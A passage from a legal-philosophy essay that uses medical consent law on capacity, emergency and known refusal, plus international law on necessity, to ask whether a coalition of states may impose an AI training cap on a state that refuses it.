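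The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires the inability to result from a temporary or permanent impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. A state has no brain, so the coalition would have to identify an equivalent, such as a collapse of the institutions that make the state's decisions, and show that it caused the refusal.

English judges expect more capacity when more is at stake. In *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson told doctors to ask whether a patient refusing treatment still had enough capacity for a decision of that importance. Even if a refusal that risks human extinction needs an extraordinary level of capacity, as the coalition might say, the state's officials would only have to understand the evidence unusually well. They could do so and still refuse. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in a Singapore law journal, records that Donaldson also said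 a patient's reasons for refusing could be irrational, unknown or even non-existent.

### Patients who disbelieve the diagnosis

It is harder to say whether a patient has capacity if he understands everything the doctor tells him but doesn't believe it. The state in the example is in a similar position because it knows the coalition's evidence but doubts the danger.

The leading English case is *Re C*. C was 68, had paranoid schizophrenia, and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon put his chance of surviving without a below-knee amputation at 15% at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital would not promise never to amputate, so C asked a court to forbid it.

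According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), the judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, divided decision-making into three stages. The patient must comprehend and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. An outside psychiatrist had testified that C could take in the information without really believing it, and that it was unclear whether his disbelief came from his illness or from ordinary conviction. Thorpe nevertheless found that C believed it "in his own way" and had made a clear choice. He prohibited amputation without C's consent, then or in the future. *The Right to Choose* takes the ruling to mean that a patient need not be rational or even sane, as long as he understands the nature and effect of the treatment.

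C's own psychiatrist was sure he could not decide. Thorpe rejected her evidence partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger, and he thought her belief that C would soon die had influenced her view of his capacity. A coalition judging a state's capacity could make the same error, because its members will be more likely to see any refusal as a failure to understand as they become more certain that catastrophe is coming.

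American courts often separate understanding information from appreciating it. *Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 2006) sorts American cases and statutes by four abilities that Appelbaum and Grisso had identified earlier. A patient may need to communicate a choice, understand the information, appreciate the situation and its likely consequences, and reason with the information. Appreciation means applying the information to one's own circumstances. A patient lacks appreciation if she accepts that her doctors believe she is ill but denies, despite objective evidence, that anything is wrong.

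The highest court of Massachusetts found a man with schizophrenia incompetent after he refused medication and denied that he was mentally ill. An appeal court in the same state had upheld Ms Candura's right to refuse amputation of a gangrenous leg, because she accepted that she had gangrene and would probably die without surgery. She would have counted as incompetent if she had insisted that the discoloured skin was only dirt.

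The coalition's strongest argument for incapacity is that the officials fail the appreciation standard. It could say that they can recite its case but still deny that the danger applies to their own data centres. But Berg and colleagues limit how the standard can be used. As examples of objective evidence for a diagnosis, they give symptoms that match generally accepted criteria and agreement from other doctors. They allow a patient to reject the doctor's label for an illness as long as he accepts that he has a problem. They also reject testing whether the choice is reasonable, since that would favour whatever most patients choose. Researchers have no generally accepted criteria for diagnosing an approaching AI catastrophe, and experts who examine the same evidence disagree about it, so the officials' doubts are very different from a patient's belief that gangrene is dirt.

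Some American authorities would not disqualify a patient from deciding merely because she denies a well-established illness. A court applying a Wisconsin statute treated one patient's denial of her mental illness as irrelevant to whether she could refuse drugs for it. The legal scholar Saks argued in 1991 that a psychiatric patient who refuses treatment because she believes she is not ill may still be competent. Saks wanted the test of competence to give a central role to the legal concept of a delusion, which courts use in disputes over wills.

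### The case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh

In England, meanwhile, believing the relevant information had become close to a requirement for being judged able to decide. A judge wrote in 2007 that people who do not believe information do not really understand it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who acted for the charity Mind in the appeal described below, traces this mistake to the judge's reliance on an older appeal ruling, which said only that disbelief may indicate incapacity. Other judges then followed him.

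Their approach decided the case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh, who was 19 and had a rare, incurable mitochondrial disease. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Thirumalesh* (2024), she had been in intensive care in Birmingham since August 2022, on a ventilator and regular dialysis, but was fully conscious and could speak through a voice box. Her doctors thought she was dying and recommended palliative care. She did not accept that her prognosis was so poor. She wanted to try an experimental treatment in North America and, in her words, to "die trying to live".

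The hospital trust asked the Court of Protection, which decides questions of capacity, to approve its plan. One psychiatrist reported that Thirumalesh had capacity. A second, whom she had refused to see, concluded from her age and from research on long stays in intensive care that she did not, but he changed his mind after meeting her. By the hearing in August 2023, only the trust maintained that she lacked capacity. Mrs Justice Roberts nevertheless ruled that Thirumalesh lacked capacity because she could not use or weigh information she did not believe. Thirumalesh died the following month.

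Her parents appealed, and in July 2024 the Court of Appeal set the ruling aside. Lady Justice King held that the statute contains no separate requirement of belief. A court may conclude from disbelief that someone cannot understand or weigh the information, but it does not have to. Roberts had also given too little reason for rejecting the experts' unanimous view. King did not need to decide whether a court could still have found incapacity by giving disbelief its proper weight. With the ruling set aside, the ordinary presumption of capacity applied. ICLR's law report, *University Hospitals Birmingham NHS Foundation Trust v Thirumalesh (decd) and others* (2024), lists three earlier decisions that the court disapproved, the latest from 2023.

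Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) argues that Thirumalesh's beliefs came from her desire to survive and so expressed her autonomy. Wishful thinking can also distort a choice, but if the argument holds, a government's hope for economic growth can hardly make a state unable to decide. Thirumalesh's disbelief could not settle whether she had capacity, even though the medical evidence against her was overwhelming. The evidence about AI catastrophe is much more contested, so a state's disbelief is even weaker evidence that it is unable to decide.

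### A drunken patient who objected

Some patients lack capacity even though they clearly say no. Craig Miller arrived at Rhode Island Hospital after a car accident with a blood alcohol level of 0.233%, roughly three times the usual American limit for driving. The emergency doctor wanted to perform a peritoneal lavage, a surgical check for internal bleeding that washes fluid through the abdomen. According to LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?*, Miller asked what the staff were going to do, became belligerent when they told him, and tried to leave. They restrained and sedated him and carried out the procedure.

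A jury found the hospital liable for battery. It awarded Miller $10,000 in compensation and $100 in punitive damages, according to the Supreme Court of Rhode Island's opinion in *Miller v. Rhode Island Hosp* (1993). The trial judge had not let the hospital rely on the emergency exception. By LSU Law's account, the supreme court thought the exception was appropriate in such a case. The doctors did not yet know whether Miller was bleeding internally, so the exception could cover a procedure to find out.

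This helps the coalition somewhat, because its inspectors also want to find out whether something dangerous is happening. But the hospital had evidence of Miller's condition that did not depend on his refusal. A laboratory could measure his blood alcohol, and the alcohol's effect would wear off by the next day. Berg and colleagues group the case with those about whether the patient can understand the relevant information, so being drunk matters because it can impair understanding. The coalition has nothing comparable to the blood test if its only evidence of incapacity is that the state rejected the cap.

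### Mill's bridge

The coalition could drop the claim of incapacity and argue instead that the state doesn't know that what it is doing is dangerous. John Stuart Mill considered this kind of case in chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859). A man starts to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks that a public officer or anyone else may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

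Mill allows force only when harm is certain. If there is only a danger of harm, nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk, so others should warn him but must not stop him by force. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect fully.

If a state were about to start a training run that was certain to cause disaster, and its officials didn't know of the danger, Mill's reasoning might justify the coalition in stopping the run until it had told them. But the state in the training-cap example has already been warned. Most people who fear AI catastrophe also claim only that it is possible or likely, and when harm is uncertain, Mill leaves the decision to the person at risk. His argument assumes that the walker endangers only himself, so it does not address the separate argument that a training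 run might harm other countries.

Medical practice allows less intervention than Mill does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple misunderstanding. There is no time to correct it, and refusing will leave him moderately disabled, but doctors still may not strap him down and operate. Philosophers disagree about why, and some, including Feinberg, have defended intervention in somewhat similar cases.

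Supplying the missing information usually shows whether someone is ignorant or disagrees. If the walker turns back when he learns that the bridge is rotten, he was ignorant of the danger. If he understands the warning and keeps walking, he disagrees about either the state of the bridge or whether crossing is worth the risk. More information may still change his mind, but he is no longer choosing out of ignorance.

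A warning can also fail because the listener distrusts the speaker. Enoch adapts Mill's case so that the two people share no language and an interpreter is on the way. A state that hears of the danger only from its commercial rivals faces a similar problem because it cannot easily tell a warning from a negotiating tactic. The coalition should offer evidence that does not depend on trust, such as tests that the state's own scientists can repeat. Until it does, it cannot claim to have taken all practicable steps to help the state decide.

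### A functioning state

The government in the example can understand the evidence, keep records of it, weigh it against economic costs and announce a decision, so it has all four abilities in the English test. Most real governments that have objected to AI rules have had these abilities too.

The coalition might argue that a government's refusal is invalid because AI companies have captured it. In *Re T*, a woman signed a form refusing blood under the influence of her mother, a devout Jehovah's Witness, and the Court of Appeal held that this undue influence made the refusal ineffective. It was also uncertain whether anyone had told her that she might need a transfusion to survive. Lobbying by large companies is an ordinary part of politics in many countries, probably including the coalition's members. Proof that a company had bribed the responsible minister would be a better parallel, but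 the remedy would still be a new decision by officials who had taken no bribes.

One could also argue that governments racing to build powerful AI fall under Mill's exception for people too excited or absorbed to reflect. This may be partly true, but if competition destroys the capacity to decide, any coalition members that build advanced AI have lost it too.

Because the functioning state has capacity, the coalition cannot rely on incapacity to do more than inform and persuade it. Even if the state were found to lack capacity, the coalition could not simply do as it chose. Section 4 of the English statute requires anyone deciding for a person without capacity to consider that person's past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the decision. The state's objections would therefore still count in deciding what was in its interests.

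No suitable body exists to rule that a state is unable to decide, either. Berg and colleagues note that in most American jurisdictions doctors assess a patient's abilities, but only a court can declare the patient incompetent. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and international law has no established procedure for declaring a working government incompetent. In practice, the coalition itself would have to judge the capacity of a state it was in dispute with.

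### A state without a government

A state can lose its government and still be a state. After President Siad Barre fled the capital in January 1991, Somalia had no functioning central government, but it remained a member of the United Nations. Nobody could agree or refuse on its behalf, which made it about as close to an unconscious patient as a state can be.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, issued draft articles in 2016 on protecting people in disasters. Under the articles, outsiders need the affected state's consent before they provide assistance. The state must not withhold consent arbitrarily, and must answer offers of help in good time "whenever possible". That phrase allows for a state that has no government to answer, but no article lets outsiders presume its consent. The drafts do not bind states as a treaty would.

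A state overwhelmed by a disaster may still be able to decide. Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in May 2008 and left more than 130,000 people dead or missing. The military government could not cope, but it was still functioning. It kept many foreign relief workers out for weeks and went ahead with a constitutional referendum in much of the country days after the storm. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested that the United Nations Security Council authorise aid deliveries without the government's agreement. Other governments resisted, and access improved after the UN Secretary-General and Myanmar's South-East Asian neighbours negotiated with the generals.

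If the 2016 articles had applied, a lawyer could have argued that Myanmar was withholding consent arbitrarily. If that argument were correct, Myanmar would have breached a duty, but France would not have gained the power to consent for it. According to the commission's commentary, a refusal is not arbitrary if the state is able and willing to respond adequately with its own resources. A state with effective limits on its own training runs could give a similar reason for declining the coalition's cap.

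A real absence of government would justify more, though probably not the whole cap. Suppose a civil war left a large data centre running a dangerous experiment with no authority in charge of it. Outsiders would have a respectable argument for shutting the experiment down and guarding the building until a government could take over, but a much weaker one for committing the country to permanent inspections. A person deciding for a patient in England must consider whether and when the patient is likely to regain capacity. Similarly, a new government could decide for itself whether to accept inspections.

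The Security Council would be the obvious body to judge whether a government had ceased to exist. In December 1992 it authorised a US-led force to make Somalia safe for relief work, and described the situation as unique. But the council acted under its own powers in the UN Charter and did not claim that Somalia would have agreed.

### A population that its rulers silence

Under a dictatorship, the coalition may prefer to treat the people as the patient. Millions of adults can understand the danger of AI and form a view about it, but their rulers punish anyone who expresses a view they oppose. The coalition could argue that these adults are unable to communicate a decision.

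Under the English test, inability to communicate counts as incapacity only if it results from an impairment of mind or brain. A patient whose relative holds a hand over her mouth does not lack capacity, and the doctor's first duty is surely to get the hand removed. For a silenced population, the equivalent is to look for safe ways for people to speak, such as secret ballots, uncensored communications, or contact with exiles. Their silence is not evidence that they would side with the coalition against their government if they could speak.

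The survivors of Nargis are the coalition's strongest example. Hungry people whose houses had just washed away almost certainly wanted food and clean water, whatever the generals said. Outsiders could be confident of this because they could see the need, and nearly everyone in that position would want it met. It is much less obvious that people would want a limit on computing power. Such a limit would also work through inspections and economic pressure, whereas food aid goes directly to people who can each accept or refuse it.

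When the people cannot speak, outsiders may therefore help them speak and offer benefits that individuals remain free to refuse, but this does not make the coalition their representative. The population is the proper judge of what it wants. Until it can speak, an independent body with no stake in the AI industry would be better placed to assess the evidence than a group of rival governments.

### A public that knows little about AI

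Most voters have never read a technical paper on AI risk. An expert might conclude that their opinions about the training cap are worthless and that someone better informed must decide for them.

However, a patient who has never heard of her disease has capacity as long as she can follow an explanation. The explanation must suit the patient, so a doctor learns little about her capacity if she can't follow a journal article. Similarly, voters need to know roughly what the cap would prevent, what it would cost, how certain the experts are, and who would carry out the inspections, but they don't need to understand how a model is trained.

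Another reason to ask patients, according to Berg and colleagues, is that doctors have technical expertise but patients know their own values. Similarly, the public knows things that AI researchers don't, such as how much economic growth it would give up for a given reduction in risk. Opinion surveys can record some of this, though they may mostly measure first impressions.

Public ignorance can justify explaining the stakes to people, and perhaps delaying an irreversible decision while they learn, but not foreign control, because the public in the coalition's own countries is probably just as uninformed. Those countries handle this problem by having voters elect representatives, who consult experts and can be voted out. If the refusing state has such institutions, they should judge whether its citizens know enough.

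### Future people

Of the groups that might count as unable to decide, only future people would still be unable to answer after an explanation, an election or a ceasefire, because they do not exist yet. An AI catastrophe could prevent billions of them from living. If someone has to speak for people who cannot speak for themselves, future people have an unusually strong claim to be represented.

Presuming an unconscious patient's consent depends on the patient already having beliefs and values, even if the doctor knows nothing about them. Future people have none yet, so anyone deciding for them would have to rely on their interests, as Swiss law does for adults who have never been able to express a wish. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a further puzzle famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so affect which people will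 exist. Different people might exist with the cap than without it, and either group could be glad of the policy that led to their existence.

Even without that puzzle, the coalition would be imposing the cap on a state that exists now. Berg and colleagues begin their article with a heavily sedated woman who is twenty-six weeks pregnant and dying of cancer. An emergency caesarean might save the fetus but would probably shorten her life. They ask whether she is competent to agree to it, because the surgeons would be operating on her. Whatever the surgeons owe the fetus, they can't presume her consent because the fetus can't speak. Nor can the coalition presume a present government's consent on the grounds that future people can't speak. The interests of future people may still give that government strong reasons to accept the cap, and other countries strong reasons to press for it.

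Future people cannot answer, and that is a reason to give them an advocate. Wales, for instance, has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot veto those decisions. A similar international advocate could take part in negotiations over the cap. The coalition should not appoint itself to the role, because the refusing state could claim it too. Its officials might say that future people would want the medicines and wealth that advanced AI could bring, and would resent a cap that delayed them.

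## Whether there is time to ask

Acting without asking a state that is competent to decide might still be justified if catastrophe would strike before anyone could ask it. The bystander tackles the pedestrian in the road because there are only seconds left, not because he doubts the man's competence. To defend the cap in the same way, the coalition has to show how soon the harm will come and how long asking would take.

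### Urgency in the medical rule

Under the emergency exception, a condition is urgent if serious harm would come before the doctor could get an answer from the patient or from someone entitled to decide for her. Even a severe condition is not urgent if there is time to ask. A tumour that will kill a patient next year can wait until she wakes from the anaesthetic this afternoon, but a blocked artery that will destroy her leg within hours cannot. *Consent and dementia*, from the German bioethics centre DRZE, describes a similar rule in the German Civil Code. If a patient with advanced dementia has left no instructions, the doctor needs a representative's consent unless the treatment cannot wait.

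According to LSU Law, few cases test the exception directly. Some of the clearest rulings on urgency concern surgeons who had time to ask and operated anyway. In *Pratt v. Davis* (1906), the Illinois Supreme Court considered the case of a woman of about forty who had entered a Chicago sanitarium with epilepsy. Her surgeon, Pratt, operated in May 1896, and she went home some weeks later. When she returned in July, he removed her ovaries and uterus without her consent. He argued that she was too ill to decide and that her husband had authorised the operation, but the court found no evidence that her husband had agreed.

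The court accepted that in a real emergency a surgeon has a duty, as well as a right, to operate without consent. Pratt had faced no such emergency, and the court upheld a $3,000 award against him.

Unlike Pratt, a Kentucky surgeon named Dr Scobee could point to a sudden danger. Macine Tabor was twenty, and legally still a minor, when he operated on her for appendicitis. He found her Fallopian tubes swollen, sealed and full of pus. He feared they would burst and cause peritonitis, so he removed them while she was under anaesthetic, reasoning that they would have had to come out "within six months anyway". He did not get consent from her stepmother, who was apparently in the hospital. Other doctors approved of his decision, and a jury found for him.

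Milliken (1952), in *Tabor v. Scobee*, reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. He accepted that leaving the tubes in place was dangerous and that delay might have been fatal. But the evidence did not show that Tabor would probably have died immediately without the operation, and there was time to let her and her stepmother consider it. The trial judge had told the jury to excuse the surgeon if the tubes would have endangered her life and health. That instruction covered a danger that might arise months later and left out whether the surgeon could have asked the stepmother.

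Under Milliken's replacement instruction, the surgeon could defend the operation by showing either that the tubes were about to rupture or that a separate operation later would have put Tabor in undue danger. In either case, the surgeon also had to show that getting consent at the time was impracticable.

### When acting later would be worse

The coalition could adapt a subtler argument from the second defence, conceding that catastrophe is years away but arguing that the cap will be much harder to impose by then. Once a state has stockpiled advanced chips, export controls become much less effective. If researchers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, inspectors may no longer be able to find the training runs.

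In 1988 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) accepted that presumed consent can sometimes justify extending an operation when the patient's life is not in immediate danger, because stopping would expose the patient to a second and perhaps riskier operation. The court limited that idea in BGH (1999), a case about two gynaecologists who sterilised a 24-year-old woman during a Caesarean. Her uterus had torn and bled heavily, though the bleeding soon stopped. The doctors feared that the uterus would rupture in another pregnancy and kill her or the child.

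The court put the risk of a life-threatening rupture in a future pregnancy at under 4%, and doctors could manage it with ultrasound scans. The woman could also use contraception, or choose sterilisation later by a gentler method. Sterilisation was irreversible, and waiting would have done her little harm. The BGH held that presumed consent requires a considerable danger to life or health, and that a doctor can't normally extend an operation merely to spare the patient a second one. Since every operation is a burden, allowing this would leave very little of the patient's right to decide. The doctors also knew that she had rejected sterilisation before the operation.

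A coalition might answer that the cap is reversible and the catastrophe is not, whereas in the German case the irreversible step was the treatment. This difference favours the coalition. But the surgeons could not wake their patient to ask, while the refusing state can answer at any time. The coalition therefore still has time to ask, though it has good reason to ask sooner if the opportunity to impose a cap is closing.

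### The Danube dams

International law has a counterpart to medical urgency. A state may sometimes plead necessity to excuse breaching an obligation, but only if, among other conditions, it faced a grave and imminent peril. The International Court of Justice explained what "imminent" means in its 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment.

Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. In February 1989 Hungary signed a protocol to speed up the work. Three months later it began to suspend its share of the work, which it eventually abandoned. It said the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the wildlife of the river plain.

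The court readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in protecting this environment. But it held that a state must establish the peril at the time it acts, and that fear of a possible peril is not enough. Imminence means "immediacy" or "proximity" and goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". The court added that a distant peril can still count as imminent once a state has established that it is certain and inevitable. For example, if astronomers confirmed that an asteroid would hit the Earth in thirty years, the collision could count as imminent.

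Hungary's evidence did not meet either standard. The damage it feared would come mostly from slow natural processes whose effects nobody could easily assess. The Hungarian government itself had spoken of "uncertainties" and asked for new studies. In June 1989, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had written that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished. A peril this uncertain was not imminent, so the court did not have to decide which country's scientists were right. It also noted that the two governments were still negotiating and might have changed the project without abandoning it.

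One of the dissenting judges in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, Herczegh (1997), complained that part of the judgment gave ecology only "a very modest place". He agreed that judges cannot settle questions of biology or hydrology, but he thought they should have ruled on the legal consequences of facts that one country alleged and the other admitted or left unanswered.

The coalition could use Herczegh's approach to narrow its dispute with the state. For instance, if the state's own scientists agreed that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, the coalition could argue from that admission without first settling whether AI systems will escape human control. It would still have to show that the resulting harm was near or certain.

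### How soon forecasters expect advanced AI

Most published forecasts predict when AI will reach some level of ability. They don't directly predict a catastrophe, so they can answer at most part of the question of whether one is imminent. Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades may also have defined that level of ability differently.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, known as superforecasters. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters'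 was 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, were much earlier. In July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, meaning a single system that can pass several tests, including one of human-like conversation, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. They expected a system to pass a more demanding set of tests in October 2032. That set includes a two-hour conversation with expert judges and the assembly of a model car.

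Other researchers extrapolate from recent trends. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four to four and a half months. If that pace continued for two years, AI systems would handle tasks 40 to 64 times as long as they do now. More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, were more tentative in a September 2026 paper. They wrote that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026).

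Someone who trusts the earliest of these dates has good reason to worry about slow diplomacy. But a system that can do months of research might not cause a catastrophe. To argue from a forecast of ability that the peril is imminent, the coalition would also need to show how likely such a system is to cause mass death and how soon after it arrives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. If a coalition could establish both that claim and that somebody would build such a system unless stopped, it could use the International Court's qualification about distant but inevitable perils, even without knowing when the catastrophe would happen. But their claim is currently one of the most disputed in the field.

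### How long asking takes

States often take years to conclude a treaty. In 1961 the UN General Assembly approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, but China and France did not join until 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer to negotiate. A working group in Geneva took up the subject in 1980, governments signed the treaty in 1993, and it came into force in 1997.

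Governments can move faster after a disaster, especially if the treaty requires little of them. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September states had adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It took effect a month later. But a duty to report accidents is much easier to accept than foreign inspectors in every large data centre.

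The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. More than two years later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two governments have agreed to talk but are still far from agreeing to limit training.

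These histories show how long it takes to get states to agree, but the medical rule depends on how long it takes to get an answer. If a patient refuses surgery, the surgeon can't claim there was no time to ask just because persuading her would take months. In the training-cap example, the coalition has asked and the state has replied, so the coalition can claim only that there is no time to persuade the state, which is not the kind of urgency the medical rule requires.

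A fair request takes longer than a telephone call. Milliken wanted Tabor and her stepmother to have a chance to weigh the decision, and a government might reasonably want several months to test the coalition's evidence and consult its parliament. Asking a state properly therefore probably takes between a few hours and a year or so. In a crisis, such as a model already copying itself onto foreign computers, even a few hours might be too long. That would give the coalition a case for stopping that model, but a much weaker case for permanently capping everyone's training runs.

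### The risk of waiting

A simple calculation shows how much may depend on delay. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in any year is *h*, provided that none has happened yet, and that this chance stays the same from year to year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of a catastrophe while the coalition spends *T* years asking is therefore

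1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

The table applies the formula to three waiting times. Five months is about how long states took to adopt the convention after Chernobyl, and seven years is a little more than the gap between the Irish resolution and the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. The yearly chances are illustrative values, not estimates.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Five months | Two years | Seven years |
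|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 4% | 19% | 52% |

Negotiating for two years looks reckless if the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year, but if the chance is 0.1% a year, the delay adds a risk of about one in five hundred.

These figures measure the risk added by waiting to ask only if the cap would remove all the danger at once. If the cap cut the yearly chance from 10% to 8%, two years of waiting would add about 3.6 percentage points of risk, not 19. If imposing it drove the state to train models in secret, the cap might add to the danger. The yearly chance is also unlikely to stay constant. Someone who thinks that only AGI could cause a catastrophe, and who accepts the experts' median date of 2050, should expect a two-year wait now to add much less risk than one in the 2040s.

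The bigger difficulty is that the state and the coalition disagree about *h*. Suppose the coalition puts it at 10% and the state at 0.1%. If the coalition is right, there is no time to ask the state, but one of the main reasons to ask is to find out whether the coalition is right. The coalition would be relying on its own disputed estimate to justify not hearing the state's side.

Doctors avoid this circularity because they can tell how long a patient has from blood pressure and the rate of bleeding, whatever anyone thinks of the proposed treatment. Forecasts of AI capabilities don't provide a similarly independent estimate, because turning them into a yearly chance of catastrophe requires a long series of disputed judgments.

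### Acting first on a small chance

The coalition has a serious reply, which is that the risk is too high even if the state's own figure is right. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a 0.2% chance of one amounts to an expected sixteen million deaths. A cap that slows the AI industry for two years may seem a small harm by comparison. The coalition could also lift the cap if it turned out to be wrong, whereas nobody could undo the catastrophe.

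The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Bengio, describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait, they may act too late. In environmental policy, states have accepted part of the coalition's answer. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, they should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But the principle concerns states' own precautions and gives no state the right to impose precautions on another.

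The reply is weak because it depends on how large the loss would be and hardly at all on how little time is left. A 0.2% chance of extinction would be terrible whether the coalition had two days to consult the state or ten years. Milliken refused to accept severity in place of urgency, even though delay might have killed Tabor. The state can also make the same calculation with different inputs. About sixty million people die every year, and its officials may believe that advanced AI would bring forward treatments that could save some of them. The coalition should put its argument about how to balance these losses to the state, because there is time to do so.

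The reply works better for a short holding measure. If a state were days away from an unusually risky training run, the coalition could ask for a pause while both sides examined the evidence. The case for enforcing that pause would be much stronger than the case for an indefinite cap, though this leaves open how long the pause could last.

### Urgency of the coalition's own making

Now suppose the coalition had never asked. It worried about AI for years and held meetings, but approached the state only when a dangerous training run was about to begin. It then said, truthfully, that there was no time left.

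Judges in Texas disagreed about a hospital in a similar position. In August 1990 Karla Miller went into labour about four months early. Doctors told her and her husband that the baby would probably not be born alive and, if she was, would most likely have severe impairments. Around noon the parents asked the hospital not to take heroic measures. Hospital staff spent the afternoon in meetings and decided that a specialist should assess the baby at birth. She was born at 11:30 that night, weighing 615 grams, and the specialist resuscitated her. She survived with severe disabilities. Her parents sued, and a jury awarded $29.4 million for medical expenses, plus interest and punitive damages.

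An appeal court overturned the award in *HCA, Inc. v. Miller Ex Rel. Miller*, but Amidei dissented. He wrote that the hospital had eleven hours in which it could have tried to change the parents' minds, found them another doctor or gone to court, and that any urgency came from its own "indecision and delay". He thought that doctors and administrators with time for several meetings did not have an emergency.

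The Texas Supreme Court sided with the hospital in *Miller v. HCA, Inc.* (2003). Justice Enoch (not the philosopher David Enoch), who wrote the opinion, agreed that a doctor who creates an emergency by delay or inaction can't use it to escape liability. But he thought the hospital had not done this, because nobody could properly assess the baby until she was born. Any earlier decision would have been speculation, and after the birth there was no time to get the parents' consent or a court order. He left open whether the same rule applies to adult patients.

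A coalition might similarly argue that asking earlier would have been pointless because nobody could assess a dangerous model until it existed. That could excuse a late request to halt a particular model, but it would do little to justify the training cap, which limits models before anyone has built them. If the state can't yet make an informed decision about such models, the coalition can't yet know that they must be stopped.

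Governments would also struggle to claim that the danger had surprised them. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A coalition that first approached a state in 2028 would have had about five years to do so, and Amidei's complaint about eleven hours would be far stronger in that case.

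Some of the coalition's members may have contributed to the urgency more directly, by racing to build advanced AI themselves. The International Court of Justice ruled that Hungary could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, because Hungary had helped to bring it about "by act or omission". Hungary had accepted the project, slowed it down, sped it up and then stopped it. A government that funded the AI race and then cited its pace as a reason not to consult others would face much the same objection.

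A doctor who wastes the morning should still operate if the patient is bleeding to death by the afternoon, because letting her die would only add to the wrong. He can answer afterwards for not asking her while she was awake. Similarly, a coalition that had left things too late might be justified in stopping a run that was about to cause a disaster, but it would owe the state an account of the delay, and probably compensation. Hungary conceded that it would have had to compensate its partner even if its plea of necessity had succeeded.

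## What a known refusal changes

The argument by analogy works only if the coalition has no reason to believe the state would decline the training cap, but the state has already declined it. Courts have had to decide what a doctor may do in a similar position, when a patient has refused treatment and is likely to die without it.

### A refusal written in advance

A leading ruling is the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). In June 1979, Georgette Malette arrived at the hospital in Kirkland Lake unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash. Dr David Shulman, who was working in the emergency department, ordered fluids to keep up her blood volume. At about the same time, a nurse found a signed card in her purse. It said in French that she was a Jehovah's Witness, that she wanted no blood under any circumstances, and that she fully realised what this meant. It also listed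 substitutes she would accept, including one of the fluids Shulman had ordered.

Malette's blood pressure then fell sharply, and Shulman decided that she needed blood to survive. He knew about the card and gave her the transfusions himself. About three hours later her daughter arrived and told him to stop, but he refused. He said he could not tell whether Malette had left her faith, had signed under pressure, had understood the risks, or would have changed her mind if told that she might be about to die. She recovered well and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and may well have saved her life, but ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery.

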